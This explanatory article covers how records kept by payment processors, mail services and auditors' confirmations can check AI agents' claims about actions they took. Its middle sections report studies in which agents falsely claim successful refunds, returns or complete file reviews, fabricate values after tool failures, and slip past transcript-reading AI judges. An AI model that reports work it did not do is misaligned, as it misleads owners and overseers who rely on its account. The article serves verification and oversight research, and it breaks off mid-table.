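# Counterparty Confirmations and Signed Receipts as Evidence of What AI Agents Did

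## What the other party's record can show

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. It can send email, move money or change a booking. When it finishes, it usually gives an account of what it did, called a *self-report*. This may be a sentence in a chat window or a status field that reads "success".

Agents' reports of their own actions are sometimes wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the airline's database. This is a *false success*, in which an agent claims to have completed something but the state of the other system contradicts the claim. Users are not well placed to catch such errors. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, surveyed 73 experienced users about how agents fail them. The failures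 that participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

Much of what an agent does involves another party, such as a merchant that takes an order, a bank that moves money, or a mail server that accepts a message. This other party is the *counterparty*, and it often keeps a record for its own purposes, such as billing or handling complaints. A *counterparty record* is any record of the action made by the counterparty and not by the agent or its operator. The *operator* is the person or company that runs the agent and its software. The *owner* is the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. Sometimes the owner and operator are the same, but a shop that rents a support agent from a software company is an owner with a separate operator, and it may have reason to doubt both the agent and the software company. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out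 that an operator with the wrong incentives can rewrite an agent's logs before the owner sees them.

### A refund of $142

Suppose a small online shop uses such a rented agent. A customer sends back a pair of boots, and that afternoon the agent tells the shop, "I refunded $142 to the customer and emailed them about it." The shop takes card payments through Stripe, a payment processor, and sends its email through SendGrid, a bulk email service. Several records could help the shop check whether the agent did what it said.

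| Record | Who writes it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent | The agent, or the operator whose software passes it on |
| Log of the agent's calls | The operator's software | The operator, and the agent if it can write to the log |
| Refund record | Stripe | Stripe; anyone with the right access to the shop's account can also issue refunds and cancel some of them |
| Record of outgoing email | SendGrid | SendGrid |
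| Log of incoming email | The customer's mail provider | The mail provider |
| Card statement | The customer's bank | The bank, or the customer if the shop sees only a copy |

The shop can check its own Stripe and SendGrid accounts at any time, but it can see records from the customer's mail provider or bank only if the customer chooses to send them.

A customer's answer can also mislead. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, Stripe emails the customer about a refund if the shop has turned that option on and Stripe has a customer record with an email address. A customer who confirms getting an email about the refund may be thinking of Stripe's message, and the agent may have sent nothing.

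### Five claims in one sentence

An agent's statement "I refunded $142" can contain five claims: that the agent sent a request, that the counterparty received it, that the counterparty carried it out, that the action had the intended effect, and that the owner had authorised it. The counterparty is well placed to know whether it received the request and carried it out, but it has only partial knowledge, or none, of the other three.

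Stripe records only the requests that reach it. If it has no refund for the order, the agent may never have sent a request, or the request may have got lost on the way or gone to the wrong account. Any of these would contradict the agent's claim "I refunded $142". To find out which happened, the shop would need the operator's log, which may itself be unreliable.

A counterparty can easily show that it received a request, but this is often of little use. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the example of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message. These acknowledgements were of little help to applications, because "all manner of disaster might have struck after message delivery". Senders wanted to know whether the other machine had acted, and only the application on that machine could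 tell them, with an "I did it" or "I didn't".

The email in the example has the same problem. When software asks SendGrid to send a message, the service may answer with the code "202 Accepted". According to SendGrid, this means only that the request was in the correct form and is now in a queue. The email may still never go out, for instance because the account is under review or the message template has an error. The general definition of 202 in HTTP, the web's basic protocol, also leaves open whether the server will ever act on the request. An agent that gets a 202 and reports "I emailed the customer" hasn't made up the response, but it has mistaken evidence that the request was received for evidence that the email was sent.

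Counterparty records are strongest as evidence of whether an action took place, provided the reader knows what the counterparty means by its terms. Stripe marks a payment "Refunded" when it has initiated the refund, and its *Understanding refund statuses* warns that this does not guarantee the customer has received the money. Refunds also draw on the shop's available balance. If the shop had only $90 available, Stripe would hold a $142 card refund as pending until the balance grew. A refund that starts normally can also fail later, for example because the customer's bank cannot process it. The bank then returns the money to Stripe, which can take up to 30 days, and the status changes to "failed". The same entry could therefore support the agent's statement on Monday and contradict it three weeks later, even though the agent said nothing false at the time.

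The refund is meant to return $142 to the customer. That depends on the customer's bank, a different counterparty, and Stripe says it usually takes five to ten business days. Even after that, a missing credit does not prove that the refund failed. If the shop refunds soon after the purchase, the refund may go through as a reversal, which removes the original charge from the statement instead of adding a credit. A customer looking for a "+$142" line may then complain in good faith that the refund never arrived.

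Reference numbers help connect the two companies' records. For most card refunds, the shop can get an acquirer reference number, a unique number that the customer's bank can use to trace the money, though it may take up to seven business days to arrive. Reversals don't have one. Stripe's *How to trace a refund using reference numbers* explains that the usual substitute is a six-digit number that starts again after 999,999, so it is not truly unique. The link between the records is therefore weaker for reversals, which are also the most confusing to read on the statement.

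The counterparty's records help least in showing whether a person authorised an action. *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), from the South African technology site Stuff, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the person's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Even if all three records are accurate and unaltered, the dispute can remain unresolved. The retailer saw a valid access token, which the person may have approved weeks earlier for other purposes.

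Stripe enforces a few limits of its own. Refunds on a charge cannot add up to more than the charge, and the money can go back only to the original payment method. But if the shop requires a manager's approval for any refund over $100, Stripe's refund record would not show that the agent had ignored that rule.

### Hashes, signatures and shared secrets

All of this assumes that the record the shop is looking at really came from Stripe and that nobody has edited it. Three techniques address this, and they offer quite different protection.

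A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. SHA-256, a common method, turns any input into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the shop notes the hash of a refund record on Monday and computes it again on Friday, a single altered digit in "$142" will give a different result. But anyone can compute a hash, so a forger who replaces the record can replace the hash too. The person checking will notice only if they already have the original hash from somewhere else.

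A *digital signature* is a code made with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A payment processor might sign the line "order 5512, refund $142, succeeded" with a private key that it alone holds, and publish the public key. The agent can then pass the signed line to the shop. If the agent changes 142 to 124, the check fails, and the agent cannot make a valid signature for the altered line without the private key. The shop, the customer or a court can run the check without the processor's help. A valid signature ties the statement to whoever holds the key, but it doesn't show that the statement is true, since a processor with a faulty database will also sign incorrect records.

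A signature is also reliable only if the cryptography behind it is secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Those standards are the safer choice for receipts that may have to settle a dispute years from now.

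A *shared-secret code*, usually an HMAC, is computed with a secret key that both sides hold. For example, a processor sends the operator "refund $142, succeeded" with a code computed from the message and the key. The operator repeats the calculation and gets the same code, so it knows that the message came from someone who holds the key and that nobody changed it on the way. That is enough for the operator, but it is much weaker evidence for the shop, because the operator could have written the message and computed the code itself. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore says such codes provide authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation, which is protection against a party later denying that it made the message.

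### Three tests of independence

A record's independence depends on who makes it, who holds the key that signs it, and who carries it to the person checking. Auditors already distinguish the maker from the carrier. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US audit regulator's standard on evidence, ranks knowledgeable sources outside the company above internal ones, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence that comes through others. For electronic records, it also matters who holds the signing key. The shop could receive a record of the $142 refund in any of the following forms, though not every processor offers all of them.

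| Form of the record | Maker | Key holder | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor's reply, pasted into the chat by the agent | Processor, if the text is genuine | Nobody | Agent |
| Operator's log, with a shared-secret code on each entry | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Processor's notice with a shared-secret code, from the operator's files | Processor | Processor and operator | Operator |
| Receipt with the processor's digital signature, forwarded by the agent | Processor | Processor | Agent |
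| Refund page that the shop opens with its own login | Processor | Nobody | Processor |

The pasted reply's only strength as evidence is that an outside party wrote it. A language model can easily produce text that looks like a processor's reply, and the shop could not tell it from a real one.

Whether an operator's log counts as independent evidence depends on whose honesty is in doubt. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a system in which the language model only requests an action. Separate software, the runtime, performs the action and issues a record with an HMAC. The record includes the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and the time. The model never has access to the key, so it cannot produce a valid record of a call that did not happen. This protects an operator who worries that the model makes things up, but it gives almost no protection to a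 shop that distrusts the operator, because, as Figuera objects, the runtime and the key both belong to the operator.

The signature prevents the agent from altering a receipt it forwards, but the agent can still choose which receipts to forward. Suppose the processor signs a "succeeded" receipt for a refund on Monday and a "failed" receipt three weeks later. If the agent forwards only the first, the shop has a validly signed receipt for a refund that the customer never got.

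The refund page has no signature that the shop could show to anyone else, but it may be the best of the five for the shop's own purposes because the processor makes the record and the shop reads it at the source. The shop loses this advantage if it asks the agent to log in and report back, because the information then comes through the agent again.

### Confirmations and receipts

A *receipt* is a record, signed or unsigned, that the counterparty issues unprompted when the action happens. It normally goes to whoever took part in the transaction, and here that may well be the agent or the operator. A *confirmation* is the counterparty's answer to a question about a stated fact, sent directly to the person checking. For example, the shop might write to its processor to ask whether the processor refunded $142 on order 5512 and what the status is now. The processor's reply is a confirmation.

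A confirmation comes later than the first day's receipt, so it can show that a refund has failed in the meantime. But someone has to think to ask for it, and the answer covers only what was asked. Stripe allows several refunds on one charge as long as they don't total more than the charge. If the boots were part of a $300 order, the agent could have refunded $142 twice, and Stripe could still truthfully answer yes to "Did you refund $142?" The shop should ask Stripe to list every refund on the order.

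Silence also means different things for confirmations and receipts. When a request for confirmation goes unanswered, the shop at least knows that it asked. A missing receipt may mean that nothing happened, that this counterparty does not issue receipts, or that the carrier did not deliver it. A missing record is stronger evidence that nothing happened if the counterparty records every such event and the shop can look without going through the agent. Stripe creates an event each time somebody issues a refund, so if the shop searches the right account and finds no refund on the order, that is strong evidence against the agent's claim to have issued one. An email missing from the customer's inbox is much weaker evidence that the agent never sent it, because a spam filter could explain its absence just as well.

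## Agents that report success the other system did not record

If the shop looks in the right Stripe account and finds no refund, the agent's claim to have issued one is probably false. The probability depends partly on how often agents make false claims in general, which a shop can rarely measure. Researchers can measure it in a benchmark, a set of test tasks with automatic scoring, because they control the other system's database and can compare it with what the agent reported.

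### Checking claims against a database

Advani made this comparison with recorded runs from two benchmarks. In the first, tau2-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline, a shop or a telecom company, while another program plays the customer. After each run, the benchmark compares the company's database with the state a correct run would have left. Advani used 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent failed the task in 1,730 of those runs.

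Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's closing message for certain wording. Messages with wording such as "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as false successes, and those with wording such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" counted as honest failures. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Human labels for 200 of the clear cases agreed with the search 91.5% of the time. The last three columns below are shares of the failed runs.

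| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failures ended with the agent telling the customer that the job was done. These false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason at length before it answers, but it mostly used that extra reasoning to argue that the action should have worked, and it did not check whether it had.

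These figures can include actions that did happen, because the sorting rule uses only the task's score and the closing message. An agent that refunds the wrong pair of boots and then says "your refund has been processed" fails the task and counts as a false success, even though the database contains a refund.

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When they finish, they write "success" or "fail" in a status field, so their reports don't require interpreting language. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. The other two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success".

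That percentage is a share of failures, but someone reading a status field wants to know what share of the reported successes is false. By Advani's counts, the two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, and an estimated 71% or about that share of those reports were wrong. The models behind them, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, and current ones would probably do much better.

Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Mittal and colleagues also collected complaints about agents from Reddit and found 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 679 of these, agents reported actions they had not taken, which made this the fourth most common of 23 kinds of failure. But people post about what annoys them, so these counts don't measure how often agents make such false reports.

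### When the customer can check the result

The telecom row stands out because only 15 of its 442 failures were false successes. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer also has some control and can check the state independently, as a real caller can see whether their phone has a signal again.

Agents may stop making false claims when somebody else can check them, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain in the benchmark where the customer can check, and it differs from the other domains in other ways too. Agents completed 89% of the telecom tasks but only 78% of the airline and retail tasks, so the remaining telecom failures may be of a different sort. The word search may also work less well on telecom, since several of its patterns match words like "refund", "reservation" and "order". To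 isolate the cause, someone would have to run the same tasks with a customer who can check and again with one who can't.

Even if the customer's check explains the drop, it would work differently from a record the shop consults the next day. A customer who says "it still doesn't work" interrupts the agent before it can close the conversation with a false claim, while a refund record lets the shop catch the claim only afterward.

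### AI judges that read the transcript

Operators often monitor agents by having a second language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five such judges on 295 tau2-bench runs, using five ways of asking the question. He measured their performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

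The best result from any judge was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. The same judge got 0.632 when given the benchmark's own task specification, including the list of expected actions. The judges rated runs with phrases like "has been processed" as more complete whatever the outcome, so they seem to have treated confident language as a sign of success.

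If a person has time to review a tenth of all runs and the best judge picks them, the reviewer will see 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% if the runs are picked at random. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on labelled runs, raised this to 72%, although half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The classifier also reads only text. When Advani had honest failure messages rewritten in a confident tone, the classifier wrongly flagged 10 out of 50 as false successes. Its accuracy also fell sharply when it was moved from airline tasks to retail tasks or back.

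Advani also reports that judges scored no higher than 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the test compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so even a perfect judge of task completion would have given both the same verdict and scored 0.5.

The judges in this study are several generations old, and newer ones may read transcripts better. But a transcript contains only what reached the agent, so a misleading reply from the other system misleads the judge as well as the agent.

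### Replies that hide a failure

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what agents do with such replies. They wrote 1,024 questions about data in fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance or the number of items in stock. The agent had to look up each answer with a tool, but the tool never returned a usable one. In two of the eight kinds of failure, the reply had the status "error", and in the other six it had the status "ok" but the value was missing, garbled or out of date.

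The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned. On the 688 questions the tool was meant to be able to answer, 14.1% of responses were dishonest by the researchers' definition. In these, the model either stated a value the reply did not support or gave an invented reason for refusing, such as a lack of permission. Almost all of these responses occurred when the status was "ok".

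| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date data | ok | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |

"Dishonest" is a strong word for some of these, because the definition includes passing on an unusable value as if it were the answer. "The balance is #Zx!!" therefore counts, although it would fool few readers. The breakdown by type of failure comes from one fairly weak model. Three other models responded to changes in the prompt in much the same way, but the researchers tested them under only some of the conditions. All the questions were lookups, and an agent may treat a reply about a payment differently.

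Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87% by instructing the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. They also examined the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails. A counterparty can also help by returning a plain error when it has not done what the agent asked. A vague reply such as SendGrid's "202 Accepted" is harder for an agent to report correctly.

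### A forged reply

The replies in that experiment contained a clue that something was wrong. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) forged replies that looked entirely normal. They built imitations of seven websites, including Amazon, Gmail and the stockbroker Robinhood, and wrote 519 tasks for agents that work through a browser. Each agent did every task once on the normal site and once on a version the researchers had tampered with. The score depended only on what the site's server recorded at the end.

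In one kind of tampering, software intercepts the request that the browser sends to the server when the agent clicks a button, and never passes it on. The software returns HTTP 200, the web's ordinary code for success, with data that look like a completed order or a saved message, although nothing has changed on the server. In some versions the page also shows a green "Saved" banner. The interception stops after a set number of requests, so an agent that looks again and notices the problem can still finish the task.

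The main example is a task to return an item on the imitation Amazon. The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, submitted the return, received the forged 200 (success) response and declared the task finished at the fifth step without checking the order's status. The server had no record of the return. The same agent completed the task on the normal site.

There was no evidence that the agent intended to deceive anyone. It had sent the request and received a forged acknowledgement that looked valid, so its report could be honest and still wrong. The error would not show in the operator's log, and a receipt made by the agent's own runtime would accurately record the forged reply. The error would show on the order page, where the server still lists the item as not returned.

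In another of their examples, which is harder to excuse, the agent had to sell the worst-performing shares in an account and use the money to buy more of the best. The site first returned errors, then returned forged replies with the status "pending". The agent reported that it had "successfully sold all 92 shares", although no sale had gone through and it could see the "pending" status.

Yin and colleagues ran 504 tasks with this kind of forged success across the six main agents, which failed 70% of them. The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94% by model. The sites were built to mislead, so these rates don't measure how often a real merchant's site returns a false 200. Some of the agents would also have failed for other reasons. Across all kinds of tampering, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. An agent declares a run finished by taking the action that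 ends it, so it may not have claimed success in words.

People coped better than the agents. On a subset of 140 tasks, tampering of all kinds lowered human testers' first-attempt success rate by 10 percentage points, while the six agents lost an average of 22.9 points over the full set. People usually needed more clicks and time to finish a task. Like the agents, they had no special access to the server, which suggests that the agents could have caught many of these failures by reloading a page.

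### Work that leaves no outside record

A shop can check its own records for a return or a refund, but some of what agents report isn't recorded in any other party's system. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, for tasks such as checking the security of a billing system or vetting mathematical proofs. They then checked each agent's transcript to see which files it had opened. The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if the transcript contained a single distinctive line from it.

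In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Claude Opus 5 was misleading in 59% of its incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6-luna in 96%.

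The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents told to share the work among subagents, which are agents working under them, opened more files, but those whose reviews were still incomplete were no more honest about it.

The tasks were large and deliberately demanding, so these rates probably don't carry over to a single refund. They matter here because reading a file involves no counterparty. The only evidence that an agent read a file is the record of its tool calls, which the operator holds. If a shop pays for a review of 200 contracts and doubts that the agent read them all, the shop has no merchant or bank to ask.

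Developers have begun to report this behaviour in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from its subagents without verifying them. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. OpenAI had earlier traced false claims by its o3 model to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it responded by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

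Some published scores look much better. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, reports figures from an Anthropic card of June 2026. Anthropic had asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests were failing and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, Claude Fable 5 only 4.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 3.7%. In the file reviews, however, Fable 5 left files unread in 53 of 100 runs and claimed a complete review in 39 of those 53.

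One possible explanation is that the model can see when a test fails, but nothing alerts it to a file it never opened. This would fit the tool experiment, where agents reported errors accurately but went wrong when they had to notice the failure themselves. The two tests differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, a low rate of dishonesty about visible failures gives a shop little reassurance about invisible ones, for which it most needs an outside record.

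An operator can also instruct an agent to make false claims. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied with some system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) that asked it to say things it knew were false. A shop that rents its agent from an operator usually can't see those instructions.

### What a record or its absence implies

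The retail figures from tau2-bench allow a rough calculation of how much a counterparty record should change the shop's confidence in an agent's claim of success. The agents succeeded in 3,134 runs and falsely claimed success in about 421 of the 895 failed runs (47%). If they also claimed success in every successful run, they made about 3,555 claims of success, of which 11.8% were false.

Now suppose the shop looks for a counterparty record of every claimed action. Assume that a record appears for 98% of the actions that really happened and for 1% of those that did not. These two rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, and no study measured them. The 1% allows for mistakes such as matching a different customer's refund to the order. Out of 1,000 claims, the shop would see roughly this:

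| | Record found | No record found |
|---|---|---|
| 882 true claims | 864 | 18 |
| 118 false claims | 1 | 117 |

If the other system has a record, the chance that the agent's claim is false drops from 11.8% to about 0.14%. If it has no record, the chance rises to about 87%, because 117 of the 135 claims without a record are false. In the other 18, the agent did its job but the record is missing.

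A missing record is weaker evidence of a false claim if the counterparty keeps patchy records. Suppose only 40% of real actions produce a record, and the 1% stays the same. Then 529 of the 882 true claims have no record, compared with 117 false ones. A missing record now raises the chance that a claim is false only from 11.8% to about 18%. Finding a record is still nearly as convincing as before, with a 0.33% chance that the claim is false. Auditors face the same difficulty when a customer does not answer a confirmation letter.

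For other rates, let *f* be the share of claims that are false before anyone checks, *r* the share of real actions that produce a record, and *u* the share of unreal actions that seem to have one. Then:

- chance that a claim is false if a record exists = *fu* / (*fu* + (1 − *f*)*r*)
- chance that a claim is false if no record exists = *f*(1 − *u*) / (*f*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*))

A record is convincing evidence that something happened when *u* is small, meaning that the counterparty rarely records things that did not happen. If *r* is close to 1, the counterparty records nearly everything that does happen, so a missing record is convincing evidence that it did not. A counterparty can meet either condition without meeting the other.

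The starting rate *f* also matters. The next table keeps *u* at 1% and uses the false-claim rates from three of Advani's settings.

| Source of the claims | False before checking | False if a record exists (*r* = 98%) | False if no record exists (*r* = 98%) | False if no record exists (*r* = 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | 0.4% | less than 0.01% | 17% | 0.7% |
| tau2-bench retail | 11.8% | 0.14% | 87% | 18% |
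| AppWorld, two agent designs | 71% | 2.4% | 99% | 80% |

If an agent is as reliable as those in the telecom tasks and the counterparty records 98% of real actions, a shop that treated every missing record as a false claim would be wrong about five times out of six. In those cases, the agent did act and the counterparty failed to record it.

The 11.8% is uncertain. It leaves out the ambiguous messages, and would be about 17% if all of those were false claims too, but it also includes agents that carried out the wrong action and reported it truthfully. Most importantly, the benchmark scores whole tasks, while the shop is checking single actions. One retail task may involve a refund, an exchange and a change of address. An agent that gets only the address wrong fails the whole task, but the shop would still find a correct record of the refund.

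The record rates also depend on when and how the shop checks. Some of the tampered sites in the browser experiment returned out-of-date pages, and real systems can lag in the same way. A refund that is missing after ten seconds may be there an hour later, so *r* is lower when the shop checks too soon. This matters most when an agent does the checking, because it may issue a second refund if it doesn't see the first.

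A shop can estimate *r* for its counterparties. It could take 50 refunds that customers have confirmed on their card statements and count how many appear in its Stripe account. If all 50 do, a missing refund is a good reason to doubt the agent. If the shop does the same with 50 emails that were sent and customers can find only 20, a missing email is very weak evidence that the agent didn't send it.

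## Audit confirmations and how they have been forged

Auditors asked outside parties to check companies' claims long before AI agents existed. If a furniture wholesaler's books show that a hotel owes it $80,000, the auditor writes to the hotel to ask about the debt, and the hotel's reply is called a confirmation.

US auditors have had to confirm receivables, meaning money that customers owe, since 1939. The PCAOB (2023) traces this rule to the case of McKesson & Robbins, a company that fraudulently reported inventories and receivables. Its auditors carried out other checks but did not write to the customers, and missed the fraud. From 1942 until the early 1970s, auditors who had not confirmed a company's receivables had to disclose this in their report.

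The current US rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. It replaced a standard from the early 1990s, when most replies came by post. The PCAOB wanted the rules to cover email and the firms that now carry requests electronically. It had also kept finding auditors who failed to control requests and replies in transit.

### How an auditor asks

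The auditor chooses which debts to check, because the wholesaler could otherwise offer ten real customers and leave out an invented one. The auditor also has to send the requests and receive the replies. None of this can be left to the wholesaler's internal auditors, although they may help with other parts of the audit.

Each request should go to someone who knows the answer, which at the hotel probably means the clerk who pays suppliers. The auditor has to make sure the address is right and consider any sign that the recipient is biased. For instance, if the hotel belongs to the wholesaler's brother, its confirmation is weaker evidence. If nobody suitable is available, the auditor looks for other evidence.

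Confirming the amount can show that the debt exists without revealing an unwritten side agreement, such as a promise by the wholesaler to take all the furniture back in March. When a complex or unusual deal carries a significant risk of misstatement, the PCAOB tells auditors to consider confirming its terms too.

The auditor can word the request in different ways:

| Form | What the auditor asks the hotel | What silence means |
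|---|---|---|
| Positive | "The books show that you owe $80,000. Do you agree?" | The question is still open |
| Blank | "How much do you owe?" | The question is still open |
| Negative | "The books show that you owe $80,000. Reply only if you disagree." | The hotel agrees, or nobody read the letter |

A blank confirmation form can give better evidence than one that states the balance, because the clerk has to look up the number. A clerk who is given the balance can sign without opening the ledger, and the auditor can't tell whether the clerk checked. But a blank form takes more effort, so fewer people return it, and the auditor needs other evidence more often.

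With a negative request, the auditor usually gets no reply and has to treat silence as agreement. The PCAOB therefore no longer accepts negative requests alone as sufficient evidence. Auditors can still use them to supplement other tests, for example when there are many small, similar balances, the risk of error is low, and the auditor has good reason to expect few disagreements. The previous standard allowed auditors to rely more heavily on negative requests under similar conditions.

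The auditor must send the request directly to the hotel, and the hotel must reply directly to the auditor. If the hotel sends its answer to the wholesaler by mistake, the auditor asks the hotel to send it again. If no second reply comes, the auditor records a non-response, even if the wholesaler has handed over a genuine letter from the hotel. An answer given only by telephone also counts as a non-response.

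A reply to a confirmation request may be false. Warning signs include a different address from the one the auditor wrote to, a missing signature, and the absence of the original request or email chain. If the auditor cannot establish that the reply is reliable, it doesn't count, and the auditor has to find other evidence.

Auditors call a reply that differs from the company's figure an *exception*. Suppose the hotel answers that it owes $65,000. The wholesaler may have inflated the debt or kept poor records, or the hotel may have mailed a $15,000 cheque on December 30 that arrived in January. The auditor has to find out which, usually from outside documents such as the bank's record of the cheque.

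When a positive request goes unanswered, the auditor follows up. If there is still no answer, the auditor performs what the PCAOB calls alternative procedures. For the hotel's debt, the auditor might read the delivery documents or check whether the hotel paid $80,000 in February. The auditor can skip this work only if the unconfirmed items would be too small to matter even if all of them were completely false. The lack of a reply is also a reason to reconsider the risk of fraud.

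Many confirmation requests now go through intermediary firms that pass messages between auditors and banks. Before using one, the auditor has to find out how it prevents tampering, whether those controls work, and whether the company under audit could override them, for example because it owns part of the intermediary. If the company could override them, the auditor must not use that intermediary.

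The auditor can also read the outside party's records directly. The PCAOB requires either a confirmation or this kind of direct access for cash held by a bank and for receivables. For receivables only, an auditor whose experience shows that neither is feasible may rely instead on documents from outside parties that the company holds.

Auditors in many other countries follow the international standard, ISA 505. The procedure is similar, but the international rules do not require auditors to confirm cash or receivables in every audit. ISA 505 also allows negative requests as the only detailed test of an item if the risk is low, the company's controls work, the balances are small and similar, and the auditor expects very few disagreements and has no reason to think people will ignore the letters. If managers refuse to let the auditor contact someone, ISA 505 requires the auditor to ask why,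 consider whether the refusal suggests fraud, and look for other evidence. AS 2310 has no procedure for such refusals.

### How often people notice an error

Caster, Elder and Janvrin (2008) reviewed the research on how well confirmations work in *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use and Effectiveness*. They concluded that confirmations can be effective evidence that a receivable exists. The main obstacles were low response rates, mistakes by the people who replied, and a tendency to notice errors in one direction more than the other.

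In much of this research, researchers put a known error into a request, sent it to a real customer and checked whether the customer objected. Yeary (1975), in *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable*, ran one such experiment and reviewed several earlier ones. In the first, from 1967, Davis, Neter and Palmer altered a code number on bank statements. Sauls raised the balances of bank loans in 1969, and Hubbard and Bullington changed the amounts a fuel distributor's customers appeared to owe in 1972. Warren (1973), in *Selection Among Alternative Confirmation Forms*, used loan and savings accounts at a credit union.

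| Experiment | Error in the request | Noticed on positive requests | Noticed on negative requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, Neter and Palmer | Wrong code number | 59% | 44% |
| Sauls, bank loans | Balance about 10% too high | 43% | Not tested |
| Hubbard and Bullington | Balance about 2–6% too high or too low | 51% if too high, 46% if too low | 44% if too high, 35% if too low |
| Warren | Balance wrong by 5% or 10% | 29% | 17% |
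| Yeary | Balance wrong by 5% or 20% | 46% | 19% |

Customers missed or ignored many of the errors in every experiment. The percentages are not fully comparable, because a code number matters less to most people than a debt, and Sauls had only 30 misstated loans. Hubbard and Bullington had the replies sent to the fuel company, so customers may not have thought an audit was under way.

Yeary also recorded wrong answers in his experiment. In April 1974 he wrote to customers, whose accounts averaged $73, of Bates Bros., a men's clothing shop in Stillwater, Oklahoma. The replies went to a local accounting firm to make the experiment look like a real audit. Customers who did not answer a positive or blank request got a reminder.

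| Request | Sent | Right answer | Wrong answer | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the correct balance | 70 | 57 | 0 | 13 |
| Positive, with a false balance | 136 | 63 | 42 | 31 |
| Negative, with a false balance | 136 | 26 | 1 | 109 |
| Blank | 70 | 38 | 8 | 24 |

Everybody who replied to a correct balance agreed with the shop, but some of that agreement meant little, because 42 of the 105 people who replied to a false balance confirmed it too. If Yeary had sent only correct balances, the positive form would have looked excellent.

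The reminders brought in more replies, but those replies were less reliable. Of the 70 customers who answered the first letter about a false balance, 50 corrected it, compared with 13 of the 35 who answered only after the reminder. Perhaps people who need a reminder are more likely to sign without checking the balance.

Yeary's counts can show how far each answer should change an auditor's mind. Assume that 10% of a company's balances are wrong, and that nobody who receives a negative request with a correct balance replies. The calculation is then the same as the earlier one for missing records:

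| What the auditor gets | Chance that the balance is wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
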